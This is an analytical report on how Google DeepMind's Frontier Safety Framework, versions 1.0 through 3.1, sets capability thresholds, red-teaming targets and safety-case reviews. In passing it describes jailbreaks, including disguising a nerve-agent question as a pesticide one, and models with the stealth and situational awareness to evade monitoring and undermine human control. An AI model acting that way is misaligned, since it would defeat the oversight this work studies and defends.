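# How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework Decides That Safeguards Are Sufficient

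## The Frontier Safety Framework and its four versions

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document that explains how Google looks for dangerous abilities in its most capable AI models and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. Three more versions have followed, most recently 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The Framework deals mainly with severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a country's infrastructure, or undermining human control. Google's safety practices under its broader AI Principles cover other harms.

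The Framework is a voluntary commitment that binds only Google. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company change its approach as it learns more about future models. California and the European Union have since placed legal duties on developers of frontier models, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research institute GovAI, treats the Framework as part of how Google meets those duties.

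METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a first developer piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one, by the GovAI analyst's count. The AI Seoul Summit, which opened four days after version 1.0 came out, partly explains the timing. On the summit's first day, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government (2024) published on 21 May. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* names Google among the signatories. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would call a risk "intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.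 The thresholds were due before a further summit in France in early 2025.

Version 1.0 came before the commitments, so it cannot have been a response to the signed text, but it may well have been a response to the Seoul summit. Semafor reported at the launch, in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, that the laboratory would discuss the Framework in Seoul the following week. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that Google had only been rushing to publish something in time and would soon share something stronger. Google's own explanation concerned future risks. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of the models of the time and said that Google aimed to have the Framework fully working by early 2025. The French deadline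 fits version 2.0 better, since that version appeared on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor noted in *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

All four versions follow the same basic sequence. Google first decides which abilities would be dangerous. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to that harm. That minimum is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches "cyber uplift level 1", one of the current CCLs, if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale.

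Google then tests its models for these abilities with "early warning evaluations." Models often do better with tools, so the testers try to give them suitable software ("scaffolding") and enough computing power at the time of use. For each CCL, Google sets an alert threshold a little below the CCL. A model that crosses it may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. For models that speed up AI research, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, allows an alert without a test score, based on the company's own record of how much its research has accelerated.

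Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks still look acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. Earlier versions also provided for a pause. In version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0 (2025), the plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 dropped the sentence. The remaining rule concerns release and allows a model at a CCL to go to outside users only after an internal governance body has approved the case for it.

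The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment mitigations apply to a model in use, and include checking users' identities and patching "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, its learned numbers, from theft or tampering, for instance by restricting which employees can access them. Deployment mitigations depend on security mitigations, because anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its trained refusals.

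Version 3.1 added a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is "significant but not severe". TCLs and alert thresholds both lie below a CCL, but an alert threshold only indicates that a CCL is close, while a TCL marks a danger in its own right and calls for safeguards proportionate to it. One of the two existing TCLs, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", applies when a model understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

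### What each version covers

| Version | Date | Risk domains | Capability levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning R&D | 7 CCLs |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; machine learning R&D; deceptive alignment (exploratory) | 7 CCLs: 5 for misuse, 2 for deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment (exploratory) | 5 CCLs, plus 2 "illustrative" ones for misalignment |
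| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D and misalignment | 5 CCLs and 2 TCLs |

No version after 3.1 had appeared by the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that 3.1 was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September. The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still divided its tests into CCL and TCL assessments, and only version 3.1 has TCLs.

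Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain, which concerned models able to acquire money and computers and run copies of themselves, after one version. It explained in a footnote to 2.0 that the new section on deceptive alignment (the risk of a system deliberately undermining human control) covered most of that danger. It also judged that the risk of people misusing such a model would not require heightened deployment mitigations. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, which concerns models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google still labels the harmful manipulation CCL exploratory.

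### How often Google tests

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single figure that combines model size, quantity of data, algorithmic progress and raw computing power. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

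The factor of six also set the size of the safety buffer. Google DeepMind committed to designing tests that it was confident would trigger an alert before a model came within a factor of six of a CCL. In a hypothetical case where a CCL lies at 60 units of effective compute, the tests must trigger an alert by 10 units. A model that triggers no alert at 9 units is tested again after a sixfold increase, at 54 units, which is still below the CCL. As long as ability follows effective compute and the tests bring out all of a model's ability, no model can go from triggering no alert to reaching a CCL between two rounds of testing.

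Version 2.0 replaced the schedule with the word "regularly" and stated an intention to test any model that might show an exceptional jump. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has carried out a full assessment before a new frontier model first goes to outside users. A later version of the same model gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Quicker checks after each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) help Google decide whether another full assessment is needed. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk.

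The newer rule has the advantage of being based on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, but it doesn't state how wide the buffer is. The alert must still come before the next full assessment, and nobody outside Google can work out how far ahead that is. The glossary of version 3.1 places the alert only "marginally earlier" than the CCL. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outruns the buffer, but it doesn't specify a rate of progress that would require it to do so.

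### How the triggers changed

The definition of the CCL for biological weapons changed considerably in sixteen months. Version 1.0 had two such CCLs, one for a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats and one for a model that could help someone with a doctorate or more to develop new ones. Version 2.0 replaced them with a single CCL, dropping the separate one for experts without comment, and extended it to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model now reached the CCL if it helped a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols enough to produce "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", compared with the same person working without generative AI.

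Google DeepMind rewrote the trigger again in version 3.0 and kept that wording in 3.1. To meet it, a model must give "low to medium resourced actors" uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm, in "reference scenarios", and this must result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Each rewording requires a different kind of evidence. An experimenter can come fairly close to testing the 2024 trigger by giving novices a model and measuring how much further they get with harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how likely each would be to succeed with and without the model, and how many would die. Experiments can inform the second estimate, but the others come from threat modelling, and a modest change in any of them can move a model above or below the threshold. The reference scenarios presumably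 settle some of these estimates, but the Framework does not set out the scenarios or define "severe". The GovAI analyst observed that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* distinguishes the CBRN TCL from the CBRN CCL by little more than the words "significant" and "severe", without explaining how they differ in practice.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described the new definitions as sharpened to single out the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment, which suggests a narrower trigger. But two changes in the wording widen it, since medium-resourced actors now count and the uplift no longer has to be "substantial". The added harm must also reach a severe scale in expectation, which may narrow the trigger a good deal. Without Google's threat models, a reader cannot tell whether a model that met the February 2025 definition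 would also have met the September one.

The Framework dropped the numbers from its CCLs in the other domains, and no CCL has contained a figure since version 3.0 was published in September 2025. Version 1.0 illustrated its first CCL for machine learning research with a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0's cyber uplift CCL required attacks to become at least ten times cheaper than with the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 merged it with a second cyber CCL, on automated attacks, and replaced the tenfold threshold with the formula about expected harm.

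Version 3.0 also narrowed the research CCL. In 2.0 it applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, but in 3.0 it applies only to one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, this means a model reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, so the framework depends heavily on the alert threshold that is supposed to come first. Google DeepMind argues that its own progress is good evidence of what a model makes possible, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

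Version 3.1 moved misalignment from the CCLs to the lower tier of TCLs. Version 2.0 had two CCLs for misalignment. A model reached the first if it had enough stealth and situational awareness to threaten human control when left without safeguards, and the second if it could do so even under monitoring. Version 3.0 called both illustrative. Version 3.1 reuses the first, almost word for word, as the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, but has no counterpart to the second. Google relies instead on the CCLs for machine learning research to mark the point at which misalignment could do severe harm.

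These definitions determine what Google must do before it releases a model. Under version 3.1, if a model reaches neither a TCL nor a CCL, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe or significant harm. If a model reaches a TCL, Google must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. If it reaches a CCL, Google must also produce a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the severe risks are now low enough. A model just short of the CBRN CCL therefore still gets Google's ordinary safeguards, and further ones if it has reached the TCL, but Google does not have to make a safety case for them. Google itself decides whether a model has reached a level, and it concedes that such assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

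## The 2024 rule of a robustness target set before release

Safety cases played a smaller part in version 1.0, where they appeared at only one of the four levels of deployment mitigation, numbered 0 to 3. The levels also differed in the amount of "red-teaming", in which testers attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.

| Deployment level | Safeguards | Evidence | Use inside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
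| 0: Status quo | Safety training and filters against general misuse | None specified | None specified |
| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | The full set of usual industry safeguards, aimed at the specific capability | Periodic red-teaming | None specified |
| 2: Safety case with red team validation | Similar to Level 1 | Proof before release that the safeguards meet a robustness target | Some protection, such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale use |
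| 3: Prevention of access | Measures that give high confidence that nobody can reach the capability | None specified; the methods were "an open research problem" | Highly restricted and monitored |

The safeguards are nearly the same at Levels 1 and 2. Google would train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter and detect misuse, and have procedures for responding to it. At Level 1, Google could release a model once these measures were in place. At Level 2, it had to decide in advance how well they needed to work, then show that they did before releasing the model.

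### How Level 2 was meant to work

The aim at Level 2 was to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". Google would begin with a safety case based on factors such as the capability in question and the setting in which people would use the model. From this it would derive a robustness target, which set how well the safeguards had to withstand attack. It would then build the safeguards and have a red team attack them. It would release the model only if the results met the target.

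An incident ceiling limits how often something goes wrong in the world, while a robustness target describes the safeguards. To derive the target from the ceiling, Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model in a given setting. A chatbot open to everyone will attract more misuse attempts than a tool for two hundred vetted researchers, so it needs stronger safeguards to stay under the same ceiling. Google DeepMind didn't define an incident or give the period over which it would count them. An incident could be a single harmful answer or an actual attack, and harmful answers would presumably be far more common.

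### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Google expects 2,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon. It counts every successful attempt as an incident and sets a ceiling of 2 incidents a year. The robustness target is then that at most 0.1% of attempts succeed. These figures are invented.

The red team now has to show that the true success rate is no higher than 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, each test attack would fail with probability 0.999, and *n* independent attacks would all fail with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 attacks. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. Setting 3/*n* to 0.001 gives nearly the same answer, 3,000 attacks without a success. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to put an upper limit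 on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Smaller tests prove much less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the same level of confidence. AdvBench, one of the test sets it analyzes, has 520 prompts. A clean run on that many prompts would not rule out a success rate of nearly 0.6%, or about 11 incidents a year in the example.

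A test with 3,000 attacks is also hard to pass. Safeguards that let through 0.05% of attacks, half the target rate, would fail 78% of the time, because a single successful attack is enough to fail the test. Google could tolerate one success if it ran about 4,750 attacks, but the same safeguards would still fail more than two times in three. To pass the original test about three times in four, safeguards would have to let through only 0.01% of attacks, a tenth of the target rate.

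A success rate of exactly 0.1% produces an average of 2 incidents a year, but by chance about one year in three would have 3 or more. If Google meant the ceiling as a hard limit rather than an average, the target would have to be stricter and the test longer.

### Where real red-teaming departs from the example

The calculation deals only with sample size. Kaur lists two further conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test: the test inputs must represent what users will do, and robustness must carry over to attacks not in the test. Red-teaming can easily fail both conditions. It can also violate the assumption of independence, because testers reuse tricks that look promising. If 3,000 attacks consist of 30 tricks, each reworded a hundred times, they provide evidence about little more than 30 tricks.

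The success rate can also change while the safeguards stay the same. Someone may discover a "universal jailbreak", a method for rewording almost any question so that the model answers it as if it had no safeguards. For anyone who has the method, the success rate jumps from almost nothing to almost 100%. Many more people search for such methods after release than before, and they share what they find.

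In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a case that closely resembles Level 2. Their hypothetical developer sets a threshold for expected harm and does not release a model whose estimated risk is above it. They estimate risk by assuming a fixed number of independent attempts each year, spread evenly over time. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make up for this by choosing the inputs cautiously.

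Clymer and colleagues measure how long skilled red-teamers need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Counting successes among thousands of attacks would be impractical, because they define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and 3,000 test attacks of that length would take at least 115 years of work. Suppose a novice could get the necessary answers from an unprotected model in 5 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 20. The novice then reaches the same chance of success on day 25 instead of day 5. (These figures, too, are invented.) The developer combines this delay with experts' estimates of how long attackers persist, how many there are and how much damage a success would do. This gives an estimate of expected harm that the developer can compare with the threshold.

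This method needs far fewer attacks, but it depends heavily on the experts' estimates and on the red team's skill and motivation. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them for each success and excluding the developer's shareholders, who gain from a release. Version 1.0 had no such conditions for the red team. In their method, the developer also keeps testing after release. In a simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. At Level 2, Google would have had to meet its target only once, before release.

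Two other lines of research suggest that a developer can learn about rare failures without testing for each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may respond safely in a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries. They could then forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. Such a forecast is useful only if the test queries resemble those of real attackers.

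Kaur shows that a well-designed attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. In one illustration, a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. An ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. To use this result, though, a developer must know how often its red team breaks safe and unsafe models, which it can learn only by trying the same methods on models whose safety it already knows.

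### A rule attached to no capability

Level 2 was demanding as written, but it committed Google to very little. Google DeepMind called the measures at each level "illustrative" and expected to adapt them to different uses, partly because misuse of some capabilities is hard to distinguish from beneficial use. It also left matching CCLs to levels for future work. Google could therefore have placed every CCL at Deployment Level 1, where no target applied. (The "level 1" in CCL names such as "Cyber autonomy level 1" is unrelated to Deployment Level 1.) Google published no target and did not name anyone who would set one or judge whether the safeguards met it.

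Critics noticed the gap immediately. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, objected that the document contained no commitments and often used the word "aim" but never "commit". Stein-Perlman thought the Framework was too imprecise even to commit to, because Google had not connected specific safeguards to its test results. Most of the CCLs also looked high to Stein-Perlman, but nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high without knowing which safeguards go with it. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, agreed that the document was weak and summed up the problem as "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans." Mowshowitz still thought that even a very incomplete framework was far better than none.

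Google DeepMind had described the Framework from the start as "exploratory and based on preliminary research". A senior staff member replied under Stein-Perlman's post that the lab preferred to try the Framework and fix any problems first, because the science was young. The same person explained that "deployment" meant release outside the company, although Level 2 included some protection for internal use. The deployment mitigations addressed only people misusing a model, not a model acting against its developer.

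Later that year, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan accepted in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that the Framework had no commitments. They argued that what matters is whether the work gets done, and pointed to published tests of Gemini 1.5 that they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. This is a reasonable defence of Google's testing, but a weak one of its approach to safeguards. A model that poses no extreme risk needs no robustness target, so Gemini 1.5 could not show how Google would choose one. Shah and colleagues did say that matching CCLs to mitigations was a high priority.

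### The change of February 2025

Version 2.0 solved the matching problem by dropping the levels for deployment mitigations and applying a single process to every misuse CCL. Staff develop safeguards together with a safety case, a corporate governance body reviews the case before general release, and staff keep both the safeguards and the case up to date afterwards. According to footnote 6, Google DeepMind derived this process from Level 2. It made the change because the process "extends naturally" to the risks that had called for Level 3 and is "worth applying to all CCLs". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) repeated the second reason and called the new approach "more rigorous". Version 2.0 kept graded levels for the security of model weights. In Google DeepMind's view, deployment mitigations need more iteration than security does and depend more on the particular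 CCL.

The new process was broader than the old rule. Google could no longer assign a dangerous capability to Level 1 and release the model with standard safeguards and no prior proof that they worked. All five misuse CCLs now required a safety case, and a designated body was responsible for approving it. The new process was narrower in one respect, because it covered only "general availability", meaning public release without significant restrictions on users or uses, a limit that Level 2 did not have.

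Version 2.0 dropped both the incident ceiling and the robustness target. At Level 2, the safety case came first and was used to set the target. In version 2.0, the safety case is the argument that the safeguards are good enough, and staff write it while they are still improving the safeguards. In the invented example, suppose the red team gets through 6 times in 3,000 attacks, which suggests about 4 incidents a year. At Level 2, the safeguards would have missed the target and Google would have had to improve them before release. Under version 2.0, staff could also revise the argument. They might decide that 1,000 attempts a year is a more realistic estimate than 2,000, which brings the expected number of incidents back down to 2, and the governance body might find this adequate.

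The new estimate may well be better, but people who already know the test results, and whose company wants to release the model, are badly placed to judge. Medicine has had the same problem. Kaur recalls that in early drug approvals, a lack of observed side effects in small trials counted as evidence of safety, and failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for pre-registered trials, in which researchers fix their plans before they see any results. The UK AI Security Institute likewise recommends that developers begin an evaluation of misuse safeguards by stating what the safeguards must achieve, though its example requirement contains no number.

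I think the loss was smaller in practice than the wording suggests.

Google had never attached Level 2 to a CCL and could have kept any target private. The target would also have been only as reliable as the estimate of attempts it was based on, and there was no agreed figure to adopt, since METR (2025) found no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk. Still, even a private target written down in advance would have given the governance body a definite standard to hold the staff to.

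The argument that the process "extends naturally" to Level 3 is weaker. Level 3 required high confidence that nobody could reach the capability at all, which is a much stricter standard than a ceiling on incidents, and no number of failed attacks can prove that the success rate is zero. Version 2.0 applies the same procedure to both kinds of risk, with the governance body deciding whether the safety case is "adequate". The procedure has no criterion for deciding whether a few incidents a year would be tolerable or even one would be too many.

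## How a safety case is built, reviewed and revised

Engineers in other industries wrote safety cases for decades before AI developers took up the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind cited the paper in version 2.0 of its framework, when it began to require a safety case for every misuse CCL. The company's own definition, "an assessable argument" that the severe risks are low enough, mentions neither evidence nor the setting in which people will use the model.

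### Safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

In industries such as energy and transport, companies traditionally showed that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases became the main alternative. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including aviation, adopted them later.

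Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is a definition of "safe enough", such as a yearly chance below one in ten million of an accident with a thousand or more deaths, or a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver. The argument consists of smaller claims that together imply the objective. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgements, supports those claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system, which safeguards are running and how long the case remains valid.

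Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. They check whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the objective, and whether the evidence supports each claim. Good test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why those results are enough. A list of recommended practices that the developer followed doesn't qualify either, since the case has to be about the outcome.

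Typically the developer writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. In nuclear power, the regulator must approve the case before it licenses a company to build or operate a plant. Good practice is to start the case during the system's design and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. If the case relies on a safeguard working 99% of the time, the operator should measure how often it works in practice and revise the case if the figure is lower.

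Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners consider them effective, but critics argue that an adequate case is very difficult to write or review, so a poor one can create false confidence.

### A safety case for a CBRN capability

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues drew one for a frontier model, including a branch on CBRN that runs from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The invented tree below adapts that branch to the Framework's CBRN CCL. It covers one year in which anyone can use the model through an app or a paid interface, while the weights stay private.

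- Main claim: releasing the model does not raise the risk of a severe CBRN attack above an acceptable level.
  - Claim A: the model rarely gives an attacker usable help.
    - Evidence: the hours that skilled red-teamers need to get a set of dangerous answers.
  - Claim B: Google detects and bans attackers who get past the refusals before they have learned enough.
    - Evidence: the share of staged attacks that the monitoring catches, and the time from detection to ban.
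  - Claim C: attackers cannot run the model without these safeguards.
    - Evidence: the results of attempts by hired testers to break into the systems that hold the weights.
  - Claim D: when a safeguard fails after release, Google repairs it before many attackers can take advantage.
    - Evidence: how long Google took to fix earlier jailbreaks.

Feakins and colleagues also include a claim about filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering can add little to this case, because a model that has reached the CCL can give attackers dangerous help despite the filtering.

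A safety case needs an argument that connects the evidence to the main claim. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of attempts get past the model's refusals and the monitoring misses 10% of harmful conversations. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed undetected. But an attacker who disguises a question about nerve agents as one about pesticides may get past both safeguards with the same trick. If every attempt that gets past the refusals also escapes the monitoring, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. A reviewer who has the tree can ask whether claims A and B are likely to fail together. The problem would be much easier to miss in two separate test reports, one on refusals and one on monitoring.

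The tree also shows how much harder it is to make a safety case once a model is dangerous. The best-established kind of safety case for AI relies on an "inability argument", that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to take this form. They wrote in 2024 that there were no well-established methods yet for arguing that a capable model is safe, and that decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust. They still wanted developers to start writing them, because practice would improve the methods. Clymer and colleagues have since worked out in some detail a case based on safeguards, though many of its inputs are experts' estimates.

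Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL, at which point Google can no longer make an inability argument about the relevant capability. Below the CCLs, Google does rely on inability. It accepts a model's severe risks because the model should lack the necessary capabilities, but nobody has to set out that reasoning as a safety case. Buhl and colleagues, however, think a safety case should also justify the developer's thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough. The Framework doesn't require that explanation while a model is below every CCL, and once the model has passed one, the explanation comes too late to help.

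Since version 3.0, the Framework's reference for safety cases has been *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, which demonstrates an inability case, an argument that Gemini models could not successfully scheme against their developer. Such a case could help with a model that is good at AI research but poor at deception, but it offers no template for a model that can already help build a weapon.

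### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the term and basic idea of a safety case but departed from the practices behind it. Advocates of safety cases for AI cite the record of safety cases in safety-critical industries, but that record is weak evidence that they will work for AI if developers leave out the methods those industries use.

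Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. Much of the AI literature treats a safety case as a justification that a developer writes after training a model, when it wants to release it. In aerospace, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases instead tend to infer safety from the developer's failure to find problems at the end. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already built.

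Safety engineers usually remove a hazard where they can, reduce it where they cannot, and record the risk that remains. A named "risk owner" or duty holder then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. For CBRN risks, a developer would consider before training which data to leave out, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add further safeguards for those that still get through.

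This criticism partly applies to the Framework. Google applies safeguards throughout development and sometimes before a model reaches a threshold. But the safety case procedure applies to models that have reached a CCL, and Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.1 that it may choose the specific safeguards only at that point. By then, it has already made its decisions about training data.

Google's reason is that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards a more advanced model will need. This differs from aerospace, where an engine maker knows what its engine is supposed to do, while an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. But the alert thresholds weaken this argument, because they are meant to warn Google before a model reaches a CCL. Staff could draft the safety case when the alert comes and use it to shape the next round of training. Such a draft would fit naturally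 in the response plan that follows an alert, but the Framework does not call for one.

### The three steps

Google has kept the three steps from version 2.0 of the framework but changed the details of each. Staff build the safeguards and the safety case together, reviewers inside the company decide on the release, and staff revise the case afterwards.

The first step has become more detailed. Google DeepMind originally listed three kinds of safeguard: safety training, misuse filtering and detection, and procedures for responding to misuse. In version 3.0, it expanded the list for misuse to include account moderation, user verification and "bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders who report weaknesses. It also added a separate list for machine learning research, which includes limiting what a model can do, auditing it and training it to behave as intended. Staff must test these safeguards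 against the model as well as against outside attackers, because the model itself might get around them.

The third step changed in a less obvious way. In version 2.0, Google wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models, but did not require reviewers to approve the new case. Since version 3.0, any "material" update goes back to the reviewers, but Google no longer commits to making updates and says only that safety cases "may be updated". Version 3.1 added incidents to the information that can lead to an update.

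Google does not define "material" or name an event that would force it to reopen a case. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers identify such conditions, such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement to the model after release. In the tree above, the case could specify that staff must rewrite it if monitoring catches fewer than 85% of staged attacks. Without such a condition, the people who wrote the case also have to notice when it no longer holds.

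### Which uses of a model need approval

The Framework can stop a release only at the second step. Google has changed both the scope of this step and the question that reviewers answer.

| Version | Models covered | Uses that need approval | What reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Those at a misuse CCL, which then included machine learning R&D | General availability | Whether the safety case for each CCL is adequate |
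| 3.0 | Those at a misuse or machine learning R&D CCL | All external deployments; for machine learning R&D, also large-scale internal ones | Whether the safety case for each CCL is adequate |
| 3.1 | Those at any TCL or CCL | All external deployments; for machine learning R&D and misalignment, also high-risk internal ones | Whether the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case" at a CCL |

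Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before general availability, so Google could have given a model at a CCL to a thousand selected companies without one. General availability also included only releases meant for production use, so a public preview might not have needed a safety case if Google described it as experimental. Version 3.0 closed both gaps by extending the requirement to every release to anyone outside the company.

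It also brought some internal use under review for the first time. Misuse mostly requires an attacker with access, so a model that only Google's employees can use poses little risk of misuse. But a model that speeds up AI research would most likely do so at Google, and if it has aims that its developers did not intend, it could also do damage without leaving the company.

Version 3.0 required approval for large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1 instead requires it for high-risk ones, which it defines as those with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios. Its examples are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. If ten engineers let a model rewrite the software that controls access to the weights, that use now needs approval, although it might have been too small to count before. If ten thousand employees use the same model to summarise documents,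 they probably no longer need approval. The new test follows the danger more closely, but it is harder for an outsider to apply because Google has to judge which uses are high-risk, whereas anyone can count users.

Neither version requires approval for the internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse CCL. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, adequately address the risk of employees misusing it. The old Deployment Level 2 also called for some monitoring of large-scale internal use.

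### From safety case to residual risk assessment

Until version 3.1, the assessment of the safeguards was a safety case, which reviewers had to find adequate. The assessment is now called a residual risk assessment and is used more widely. It is an estimate of the risk that remains after all the planned safeguards are in place. Staff prepare one for every model at a TCL or a CCL, and add a safety case only at a CCL.

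The change broadened the procedure, because models with significant but not severe risks now go through a review they would previously have avoided. It also made the role of the safety case less clear. Under version 3.0, reviewers had to reject a safety case if they found a gap in its argument, even if they believed the model was fairly safe. Under version 3.1, they decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached". That phrase could mean that they must also find the case sound, or equally that they only need one to consider when they judge the risk. On the second reading, reviewers could accept a release while thinking that the argument for it has a gap.

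The two documents also overlap heavily. The factors that version 3.0 listed for the safety case, such as the effectiveness of the safeguards and the scale of the release, now appear under the residual risk assessment, and the glossary repeats most of them for the safety case. The safety case should presumably add structure, in the form of an explicit chain of claims that a reviewer can challenge. But Google does not prescribe a structure, so staff could satisfy the wording with a few pages of prose.

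The requirement for misalignment has become weaker. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind set out two safety cases that it expected AI developers to use. The first would show that a model was incapable of substantially undermining human control. Once a model was capable of doing so, the second would show that automated monitoring could catch its malicious behaviour. Developers would have to support the second case with "control evaluations", in which a red team tests whether the monitoring works. Both cases were supposed to hold even if the model was trying to undermine human control.

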